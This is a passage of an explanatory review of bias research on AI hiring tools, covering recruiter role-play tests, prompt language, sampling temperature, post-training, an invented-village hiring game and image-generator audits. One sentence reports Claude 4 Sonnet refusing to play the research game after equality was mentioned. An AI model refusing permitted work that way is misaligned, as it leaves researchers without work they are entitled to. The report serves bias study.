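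The two sets of postings also advertised different jobs. Agentic titles included "Construction Project Manager" and "Investment Associate", and communal ones included "Elementary School Aide" and "Receptionist". A model that links women with childcare could produce the same scores even if the writing style had no effect. The researchers therefore ran the test again with only the titles and found no significant effect. With only the descriptions, women still scored 0.69 points higher for communal postings, an effect size of 0.272.

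The researchers concluded that the description matters more than the title, and this is true of their material. But the description still reveals the job when the title is hidden. One communal description includes the phrase "care for young children", and an agentic one describes supervising a plant floor. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed two versions of a description for the same job, as Gaucher and colleagues had in their 2011 experiments.

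The race experiment did use matched pairs of postings with the same job title. One version welcomed applicants from all backgrounds and promised structured, fair interviews. The other used culturally coded language, such as phrases about a "polished" style and fitting in with tradition, which favors people who resemble the existing staff without mentioning race. In the second role, the model played a jobseeker of a stated race and rated that jobseeker's interest in the job.

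| Stated race | Recruiter: inclusive | Recruiter: coded | Effect size | Jobseeker: inclusive | Jobseeker: coded | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 0.742 | 8.48 | 6.88 | 0.698 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 0.758 | 8.52 | 7.27 | 0.640 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 0.646 | 8.43 | 7.35 | 0.551 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 0.324 | 8.11 | 7.42 | 0.355 |
| None stated | not tested | not tested | | 8.18 | 7.45 | |

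These effects are much larger than those for gender. In the recruiter role, coded wording cut the scores of Black candidates by 2.2 points and those of White candidates by 1, but White candidates still had the lowest average under both kinds of wording. The other groups fell further because they scored more than a point above White candidates under inclusive wording. Some of that lead may be reasonable, since several inclusive postings explicitly encouraged applicants from underrepresented groups. Not every model followed the average pattern, and Mistral's rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under coded wording.

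In the jobseeker role, Black personas were more interested than White ones in the inclusive postings and less interested in the coded ones. For gender, the wording made no significant difference to the jobseeker scores. These answers are all role-played, and real jobseekers who need the money may apply even to postings that interest them less.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi then removed the race label from the jobseeker task. Interest still fell by 0.73 points when the wording changed from inclusive to coded. The drop was about the same for a White persona but 1.60 points for a Black persona, so the label added 0.87 points to the drop. It added 0.52 for a Hispanic persona and 0.35 for an Asian one. The researchers conclude that the explicit label was the main cause of the differences between groups.

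This was in one sense inevitable, because without a label nothing distinguishes one persona from another. The subtraction is more useful for showing how the label and the posting's wording combine. The label accounted for just over half of the fall for Black personas and about a third for Asian ones, and the wording accounted for the rest. The researchers did not repeat this test for gender or for the recruiter role. They also did not replace the label with a name or a way of writing, which might well have produced a different result, as Tonneau and colleagues found for advice.

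### The language of the prompt

A prompt in Korean may get a different result from the same prompt in English. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, gave six models the role of a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A". The prompt described the candidate only by sex. The models then rated the candidate on 100 personality statements, 400 times for each sex in each of four languages.

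The largest gaps were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The researchers expressed each gap as Cohen's d, the average rating for women minus the average for men, divided by the typical spread of the ratings. They compared each gap with the one between women's and men's self-ratings in a country where people speak the language.

| Source of the ratings | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
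|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rating themselves | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. Claude's gap was 37 percent larger in Korean than in English. In Korean it was five times the gap among South Koreans, but that ratio overstates the effect of language, because the human figure used for comparison was less than half the one used for English. GPT-5.2's gap almost halved in Korean, yet it rose from 1.8 to 2.3 times the human one. Among the three American models, only Claude showed more stereotyping in the other languages than in English.

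The human and model figures are also hard to compare directly. The spread among people reflects differences between individuals, whereas a model's spread reflects variation between its repeated answers about the same unnamed candidate. A model that answers very consistently can therefore get a large d from a small difference in ratings. Choi and colleagues also caution that rating a stranger and rating oneself are different tasks.

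Translation also changed which statements showed the largest gaps. Claude's ranking of the 16 emotionality statements was similar in English and Japanese, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation between English and Korean was 0.26. A developer who tests for stereotypes only in English may miss the ones that appear in another language.

Other results change less between languages. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts, a Japanese company and Japanese-style résumés, and all five models tested still favored women, as several models had in Western studies. Removing the candidate's name almost eliminated this preference, but telling the models to disregard name and gender did not. A stereotype about emotionality and a preference in hiring scores are different outcomes, so changing the language can affect one without affecting the other.

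### Finding the words responsible

When a prompt doesn't name a group, the user has no group label to remove. Adding a request for diversity had little overall effect on GPT-3's job advertisements, and an employer may not know which part of the original prompt to change. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way to find out by hiding parts of the prompt and checking how the output changes.

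The method needs a measurable feature of the output, a program that detects it, and a threshold. Take an employer who asks for "an energetic ad for a craftsman to run our workshop" and wants fewer than 20 out of 100 advertisements to call the worker "he". The figures here are invented:

1. Generate 100 advertisements from the full prompt. If 60 contain "he", the prompt exceeds the threshold.
2. Replace one word with underscores and generate another 100. Repeat this for every word in the prompt.
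3. Look for any word whose removal brings the count below 20. If hiding "energetic" leaves 58 and hiding "craftsman" leaves 12, "craftsman" is an explanation.
4. If single words are not enough, hide combinations, and keep only those in which every word is necessary.

Because a model's outputs vary randomly, each version of the prompt needs many outputs. Goethals and colleagues used only 10 in most of their tests. If a prompt produces the feature 60 percent of the time in the long run, about one in six batches of 10 will contain it four times or fewer, even when the prompt stays the same.

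The researchers tested the method on political leaning, toxic language and negative sentiment, but not on hiring. In the political test, two small models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story's political leaning. One headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning stories in 8 out of 10 attempts. For one model, hiding "Trump" reduced this to 0, but hiding the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. A blank in the middle of a headline probably changes the output whatever word it covers, so the method can wrongly identify harmless words as sources of bias.

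A follow-up test suggests that the method still identifies words that affect the stories' political slant. The researchers collected the 20 words that appeared most often in the explanations, relative to how often they appeared in the headlines. They then chose 100 new headlines with many of these words, and 49.8 percent of the resulting stories leaned right, compared with 38.3 percent for randomly chosen headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the share to 31.4 percent.

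An employer could replace "craftsman" with "carpenter" in the same way, but can hide only the words in their own prompt. If the phrase responsible is in the recruitment website's system prompt, only someone with access to that prompt can test it.

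## What do later training, sampling and experience add to a language model's bias?

Two employers can send the same model the same prompt for carpenter job advertisements and still get different shares that call the carpenter "he". One possible reason is that they use different temperatures, a setting that changes the probability of each possible next word before the software picks one at random.

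### Sampling temperature

At a temperature of 1, each word comes up with the probability the model computed for it. At any other temperature T, the software raises every probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 60 percent and "she" 40 percent, and no other word is possible. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives 69 percent for "he" and 31 percent for "she".

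| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Low temperatures are popular for business tasks because they make answers more consistent. But if 60 percent of comparable training sentences used "he", and the model had learned that share exactly, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would by itself raise the share to 88 percent, a bias amplification of 28 points. High temperatures bring the shares closer together but never reverse them. They also make every other unlikely word more common, including wrong ones, so an employer can't balance the pronouns just by raising the temperature.

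Many systems also discard unlikely words. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, which keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 90 percent and drops the rest. If "he" has a probability of 92 percent and "she" 8 percent, "she" never appears. The researchers sampled answers because always taking the most likely one could hide variation in the models' preferences. An auditor who wants to know what a product does has to use the product's own settings.

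*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) repeated its pronoun tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. With no earlier pronoun to influence it, the model followed cultural stereotypes less closely at the higher temperature, as expected from the formula. When the prompt contained relevant context, temperature had no systematic effect.

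Some newer language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. The sampler sets which blanks to fill first. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) uses short stories about people in different occupations to study the bias this choice can add. The guidance scale, a setting in image generators, also matters for bias.

### How post-training changes the treatment of groups

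Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on ratings of answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Fine-tuning examples can also add an imbalance. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) searched Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public set of fine-tuning examples, for 284 occupations and found that most of them appear mainly with male words. A developer could therefore balance the original training data and still reintroduce the association between carpenters and men at this stage. This finding supports the view that bias is a data problem, since fine-tuning examples are data too.

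Post-training can also change how a model treats groups without teaching it any new association. A base model often makes little use of the details in a job application. Once post-training has taught it to weigh them, it may also use details it should ignore.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models from ten providers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, before and after post-training. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two candidates, assembled from American labor market data, and asked which candidate to interview. They wrote eight versions of one candidate, changing only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year, to suggest an age of either 35 and under or 45 and over. They used ten pairs of candidates for each of 76 occupations and ran every version 20 times, so each model made 121,600 choices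 before post-training and the same number after it.

Post-training made the models better at matching people to jobs. How well the candidates' skills, job titles and degrees fitted the vacancy explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5 percent after post-training. But post-training also widened the gap between older and younger candidates by 3.6 percentage points. The base models already chose older candidates 2.1 points less often than younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates after post-training.

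The average shifts for race and gender were smaller, at 1.5 points in favor of Black candidates and 1.1 points in favor of women. Much of both shifts came from a few unusual models. Post-training can also remove one gap and open another, as it did in IBM's Granite 4. The base version chose Black candidates 6.5 points less often than white ones, and chose older and younger candidates equally often. After post-training, the model chose Black candidates 1 point more often than white ones, and older candidates 10 points less often than younger ones.

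Allen AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so Bone and colleagues could see when the changes happened. The gaps below are in percentage points, and the last column shows how strongly the model responded to a candidate's matching skills.

| Version of Olmo | Older minus younger | Black minus white | Women minus men | Response to skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 | +2.0 | +2.6 | 1.30 |
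| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | 1.94 |
| After preference training | −9.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | 2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 | −0.1 | +2.4 | 2.38 |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the age gap and produced the largest improvement in matching skills. Preference training slightly reduced the gap, even though it relies on raters' tastes. These results come from only one model.

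It is less clear whether post-training taught the models something new about older workers. Five of the base models hardly used the candidates' skills, and the age gap grew in all five after post-training. The other five already responded strongly to skills, and the gap grew in three of them and shrank in two. Some of the models may have learned to associate age with suitability from their original training data, and only begun to act on it once they had learned to read a profile closely. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows when a bias appears in decisions, but the model may have learned it earlier.

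A graduation year also indicates how long someone took to reach their current job title, so the test may partly measure a preference for people who advanced quickly, which would still put the older candidate at a disadvantage.

The researchers ran all of this at a temperature of 1. Suppose a candidate has a 52 percent chance of selection with a recent graduation year and a 48.4 percent chance with an early one, a gap of 3.6 points. If the model picks the winner in a single draw, lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes those chances to 60 and 42 percent, a gap of 18 points. An employer who always takes the most likely answer would always interview the younger version and never the older one.

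### When many models reject the same person

A biased recruiter affects only the people who apply to one firm, and they can apply elsewhere. If most firms use similar models, other firms may reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of choosing a candidate less than half the time, about 1 percent of candidates would be systemically excluded. If the models always agreed, half would be, because one candidate loses each contest.

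The exclusion rate rose from 5.6 percent for the base models to 17.3 percent after post-training. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' choices, with demographic differences averaged out, rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. A high exclusion rate therefore does not by itself indicate discrimination, although it is hard on the people who are repeatedly excluded.

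The differences between groups are more worrying. After post-training, the systemic exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Across all eight combinations of race, gender and age, rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent for the base models and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent after post-training. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from nearly three to less than two. Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal therefore depends on whether one uses the gap or the ratio. Bone and colleagues report the gap.

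Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes research that found some evidence of shared rejection in real hiring. The research covered 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's AI. Applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere they applied than if the decisions had been independent. An earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms showed no such pattern.

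The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of applicants differ. Real applicants vary in their qualifications, so some would be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged them separately. Experimenters usually send out applications of similar quality, which removes most of that effect. The vendor's tool also may not be a language model, so these results support the general worry about shared screening more than the findings on post-training.

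### Passing explicit tests of bias

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from making openly prejudiced statements, and it does this well. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but lacked the information needed to answer them. In 98 percent of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it did not have enough information.

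They then used an indirect test, based on one that psychologists use on people. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to put "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It gave seven to each, and five of the girls' seven were arts subjects while five of the boys' seven were sciences. The score is

bias = (stereotyped share of the first group's words) + (stereotyped share of the second group's words) − 1

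which here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete stereotype. Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open Llama family on 21 stereotypes and found significant average biases for 19 of them.

In a second test, GPT-4 had to make decisions. It wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. When it had to divide two workshops between a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. Yet it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

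GPT-4's answers were much less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead of asking it to compare people, and it nearly always agreed that a female student should study science. The comparative test is closer to hiring, which usually involves choosing between people. It is still artificial, because the candidates had no real qualifications and the model had to give each of them something different. An unbiased model would have assigned the jobs at random, but the result doesn't show how much the stereotype would matter if one candidate were clearly better qualified.

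When GPT-4's word associations were more stereotyped, its decisions also tended to be more biased. However, it did both tasks in the same prompt for this comparison, so it may have stayed consistent with its first answer. Changing the temperature did not change the results. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because temperature has little effect on a choice that is already almost certain.

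All eight models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training hid the associations, left them unchanged or strengthened them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, Llama 3 70B, before and after post-training. The model's agreement with openly negative statements about "black" fell from 49.6 to 8.1 percent, but on the indirect test, where 50 percent is unbiased, its share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

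Sun and colleagues traced this to the double meaning of "black" and "white". In a smaller Llama model, they found that the base version treated the words as possibly about race, while the post-trained version treated them in these word lists mainly as colors. They argue that the model's learned caution about race was therefore not triggered. When they replaced the model's internal representation of the two words with one taken from a sentence about race, biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

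This explanation makes the finding less relevant to hiring, because résumés contain names. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model produced stereotyped pairings only 38.5 percent of the time, below the unbiased level. When a model reads "black" as a color, its answers may also reflect the old use of the word for bad things, as in "a black mood", rather than bias against Black people. The experiment shows that post-training can increase bias on an indirect measure while reducing it on a direct one. It is weak evidence that post-training makes a model more likely to reject a Black applicant, and the ten-model comparison by Bone and colleagues suggests the opposite.

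### A hiring game with invented groups

All the biases so far could have started with something a model learned in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether a model could also form new ones while doing a job. They adapted a game that psychologists had played with people. The model is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. There are 20 jobs in four categories, such as doctors and teachers in one and janitors and cashiers in another. The game has 40 rounds:

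1. The prompt announces a vacancy and says that a new Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki have applied. It says nothing else about them.
2. The model recommends one of the four.
3. The program decides at random whether the hire succeeds. The chance is 90 percent for every group in every job, which the model does not know.
4. The model learns the result, earning one point for a success and none for a failure, and the next round begins with all earlier results still in the conversation.

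Models soon began to send different groups to different kinds of work. Wu and colleagues measured this with a stratification index, which is 2 minus the average entropy of each group's jobs. Entropy here measures how evenly a group's hires are spread across the four job categories. It is 2 if they are split equally among all four, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 0 if they are all in one. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, for complete segregation.

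Choosing at random gives about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People who played the game averaged 0.84. Leading models averaged 1.39, which is more segregated than a city where people from each village can work in only two of the four categories. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 15 models, of which OpenAI's o3 segregated the groups most.

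The sorting must have come from the way the models responded to the results, because the groups did not differ and the models had no earlier associations to draw on. When Wu and colleagues gave five of the models single vacancies with no history, the combined choices showed less sorting than random picks did in the full game, so the names were not the source.

### Why the sorting happens

Anyone who learns by trial and error has to divide their choices between options that have worked before (exploitation) and options they know little about (exploration). Suppose the first Aima doctor fails, which happens one time in ten. The model tries a Reku for the next medical job, the Reku succeeds, and the model keeps choosing Rekus. It never tries another Aima as a doctor, so that one failure remains its only evidence about Aima doctors. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes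 Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had proposed this as an explanation for human stereotypes.

This behavior doesn't lower the model's score, because every group succeeds 90 percent of the time. A consultant who hires only Rekus as doctors scores as well on average as one who hires from all four villages. The harm falls entirely on the villagers, and nothing in the score would lead the model to hire differently.

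In another version, each group was best at one category of job, with success rates from 75 to 90 percent. Wu and colleagues asked the two models they tested which group was most likely to succeed at particular jobs. The models named the right group 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The small sample partly explains this, because 40 rounds contain only about ten hires per category, too few to reliably tell a 90 percent success rate from 85 percent. But doubling the number of rounds, and telling the models about it, did not help.

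Newer models sorted the groups more than older ones from the same family, even though they do better on standard bias tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results. This helps in most tasks but does harm here, because the results are mostly luck. If they are right, developers can't expect the problem to fade as models improve.

### Which interventions worked

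Wu and colleagues tried three appeals to fairness: asking the models to be fair, describing Toma City as a place that values diversity, and putting a commitment to equality in the system prompt. Each helped sometimes, but none came close to solving the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play after the system prompt mentioned equality.

Making success rare had a larger effect. When only 10 percent of hires succeeded, the models had more reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index was still 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned in writing first. GPT-4o's index fell below the random level when it answered directly. But employers can't choose how hard a job is, and with more realistic success rates, which ranged from 6 to 87 percent depending on the job, GPT-4o's index rose again to 0.82.

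Giving the models more information about each person also helped. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Adding hair color lowered it by 0.25, and adding tattoo shape lowered it by 0.44. Relevant facts worked better overall, but tattoo shape helped about as much as age did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any other detail to connect with the results, which would only shift the unfairness from ethnic groups to other groups, such as people with a particular tattoo.

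The most effective change was a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group in a job category earned one extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Once one Aima has been hired as a doctor, hiring another is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points on average, while hiring the first Reku is worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With this bonus, most models, with the exception of Gemini, sorted the groups by job less than random choice would, and less than people did under the same bonus.

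The bonus rewards exploration, so the model doesn't need to recognize a stereotype. But the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires when groups really do differ, for instance because of unequal schooling, as it did in a version where each group was suited to one category. A real employer would also face a legal problem, since many countries restrict hiring decisions that depend on a candidate's ethnicity. Rewarding a recruitment system for trying candidates with unfamiliar backgrounds or career paths might achieve some of the same effect, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

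### From Toma City to real hiring

The game makes stereotyping easy because it gives the model only each candidate's village, so any pattern the model finds must be based on the villages. The instructions also mention that different jobs need different skills, which may make the model more likely to look for a pattern. Real applications contain far more information. The refugee experiment suggests that this would reduce the effect but probably not remove it, because Gemini and Claude still had indexes of around 0.7 with the extra facts.

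A bigger difference is that the model in the game is told at once whether each hire succeeded, while a real employer may need a year to find out, and many never enter the result into their screening software. A model that reads each résumé in a fresh conversation has no past results to generalize from, so this kind of bias cannot arise. It can arise when a recruitment agent keeps notes on earlier hires, or when the employer pastes last year's performance reviews into the prompt. Wu and colleagues also tested two models in a standard agent setup, where the models reasoned and used a tool to make each hire, and the sorting remained high.

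When Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, and used jobs that people stereotypically link with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them about as strongly as before. But the same groups now tended to end up in the same jobs every time, whereas with the invented names the winners and losers varied from run to run.

If 100 employers each ran their own agent and each agent formed its own accidental stereotype, a Reku doctor turned away by one firm could find work at another. The harm would be much worse if one vendor's agent carried its notes from client to client, or if luck reinforced a stereotype that all the agents already shared, rather than creating new ones. An audit that tests single decisions would miss accidental stereotypes, because the agent has none until it has made some hires.

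### Bias among agents that show none alone

Contact with other models can have a similar effect. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) set up groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter without access to the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a larger group. The groups nearly always settled on one letter.

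Copies of Llama 3.1 70B that had to choose between the letters Q and M showed no significant preference at the start, picking M 50.8 percent of the time in 10,000 trials. By a copy's third meeting, the rate had risen to 56.3 percent, and groups went on to favor M as their shared letter. Even groups that had already agreed on Q would drift to M without any outside push.

The cause was an uneven response to experience. After an agent played M and met a Q, then played Q and met an M, it picked M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent that treated them alike would pick Q equally often, but these agents picked it only 45.1 percent of the time. Differences like this made M succeed slightly more often, and agents almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

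Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias, which is true of an agent's first move. But the uneven response is a property of each agent, and a test that gives the agent no history can't detect it. The experiment used letters, and the researchers leave conventions about gender and race to future work. Nobody has shown that a group of screening agents would settle on a shared view of older applicants in this way.

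Auditors could test for the uneven response with an extended paired audit. They would give an agent a record of past hires, swap the group labels throughout, and check that its next decision swaps too. The agents in Toma City might well pass, because they could be equally quick to reject any group whose first doctor failed. To detect that habit, an auditor would have to let the agent make dozens of hires, repeat the whole run several times, and count how many people from each group ended up in each job.

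## Why do image generators favour one kind of worker even with balanced data?

An employer who has written the carpenter advertisement may also want a picture for it. Given the prompt "a photo of a carpenter", an image generator has to show somebody, so the picture will suggest a gender, a skin color and an age that the prompt doesn't mention. Readers may take this as a hint about who belongs in the job, and the picture can also influence which users the ad delivery system shows the ad to.

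Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later audits. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew occupations to match old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that white people and men dominated the pictures for about 150 occupations. The generators in both studies are now several years out of date.

### Recent audits of generated workers

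*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. The study used five gender-neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations and generated 8,000 pictures in all. A program then labelled each person's apparent gender. The last column below is the share of women in the pictures minus their share in the American workforce, averaged over the occupations.

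| Version | Pictures showing men | Women compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points |

Measuring against the actual workforce or against an equal split makes little difference to these averages, because women hold about half of the jobs in an average occupation on the list. The choice matters more for single occupations. Women are 9 percent of American pilots, and the three older versions drew women in 12 to 20 percent of their pilot pictures, which is too many if the target is the workforce but too few if it is an equal split.

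Women have traditionally held ten of the occupations, yet 57.6 percent of the pictures for those ten showed men. Women are 82 percent of American social workers but 22 percent of those in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures. They are 48 percent of scientists but between 1 and 18 percent of those in the pictures, depending on the version.

The ranking of the four versions is less certain than the overall imbalance. The two newest were designed to produce pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but Gupta and Brown ran all four at 512, which may have distorted the newer ones' output. They also requested 100 pictures covering five occupations from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. On average, 70 percent of these showed men, compared with 84 percent for Stable Diffusion. But they had chosen those five occupations because Stable Diffusion's pictures of them were especially stereotyped, so almost any other generator would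 have looked better.

Commercial image generators can favour different genders. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, and collected 3,200 pictures. More than 96 percent of the people looked white for each generator, but Gemini's were more often women and GPT's more often men. The prompts named no occupation, so the results do not show how either generator would depict people in a particular job, such as carpentry.

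One reason for such differences is that a commercial product can include software that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced more images of women than men, and noticed that OpenAI's software had rewritten their prompts. An auditor who sees only the final image can't tell whether the model or the rewriting produced the result.

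Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found systematic gender and ethnic bias in occupational pictures from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Standard measures of that bias only partly matched people's ratings. Video shows a similar pattern. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that, across 17 occupations and seven awards, the race and gender associations in videos from OpenAI's Sora tended to follow each group's real share.

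Equal numbers would not remove every difference between groups. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators from 2022 to 2026. Their prompts stated the person's sex, race or nationality, and occupation, so the numbers were balanced by design. They scored the faces with programs that predict how people will rate a face's attractiveness. For every generator, both of the main programs gave higher scores to the faces from prompts for white people than to those from prompts for Black people.

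To check whether the programs themselves were biased, the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap for these photographs was 0.23 standard deviations under one program and 0.38 under the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for the generated faces, so the generators seem to add to whatever bias the programs have. The extra attractiveness may also harm real applicants. In a hiring experiment with 570 people, participants who had first seen candidates with especially attractive generated faces gave lower ratings to candidates with ordinary photographs.

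### How much comes from the prompt

Most of these audits compare pictures with the workforce or with equal shares, not with the training data. Seshadri and colleagues did make that comparison for Stable Diffusion. Besides the drop from 12.6 points to 4.4 described earlier, they reported the steps in between and one further test:

| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
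| Any whose caption names the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only those with no gender words in the caption | 8.7 points |
| Only those with captions most like the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.4 points |
| Any, with their own captions as the prompts | 0.7 points |

Similar captions matter because one word can refer to different kinds of people. Some training captions use "president" for the head of a business association, a charity or a cricket board. But the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders, often American ones, and nearly all such leaders have been men.

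The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because about 60 percent of the captions stated the person's gender. The model followed those captions 98 percent of the time, which left almost no room for amplification. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points. This is still small, and suggests that the model mostly reproduces its data when prompts resemble the captions.

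Employers type bare prompts such as "a photo of an engineer", so a developer would have to balance the pictures with similarly bare captions, not just the collection as a whole.

The remaining 4.4 points of amplification vary with the prompt's wording. Amplification was 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of" one. Attorneys were mostly men in portrait photos and mostly women in photos "at work". Gupta and Brown report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to wording, but they had only 20 pictures per prompt and occupation. A generator that drew 76 percent men under every wording would still appear to vary by around 9 points by chance, and the average variation they found ranged from 9.6 to 13.3 points. Seshadri and colleagues used 500 pictures per prompt and occupation, so their evidence on wording is stronger.

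Their study could not separate the effect of the training pictures from the effect of the component that reads the prompt.

### How a diffusion model draws a carpenter

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise, like the static on an old television, to a captioned photograph. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in the resulting picture, using the caption as a clue. After many millions of examples, it can do this at every level of noise, from a slightly grainy photograph to almost pure static.

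To draw a new picture, the software starts with pure static:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, the list of numbers that represents it.
2. The network estimates the noise in the current picture, using the embedding as its clue.
3. The software removes some of that noise.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, often 20 to 50 times, until a clean picture remains.

Nobody tells the network to draw a man or a woman. The static is random, and small early differences in it can lead to one face or another. If the developer trained the network on equal numbers of male and female carpenters, one might expect about half the starting points to lead to a man and half to a woman.

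Three parts of the image generation process can skew the results even when the training data is balanced. The text embedding can place "carpenter" closer to "man" than to "woman". A setting called the guidance scale can exaggerate small differences between the groups. The sampler, the procedure for removing noise from the image, can change how often common kinds of picture appear.

### Text embeddings

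Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained separately on data that it has not published. A developer who balances the image network's training pictures does not change the encoder. If the encoder learned from its own training text that nurses are usually women, it can pass that association on to the image network.

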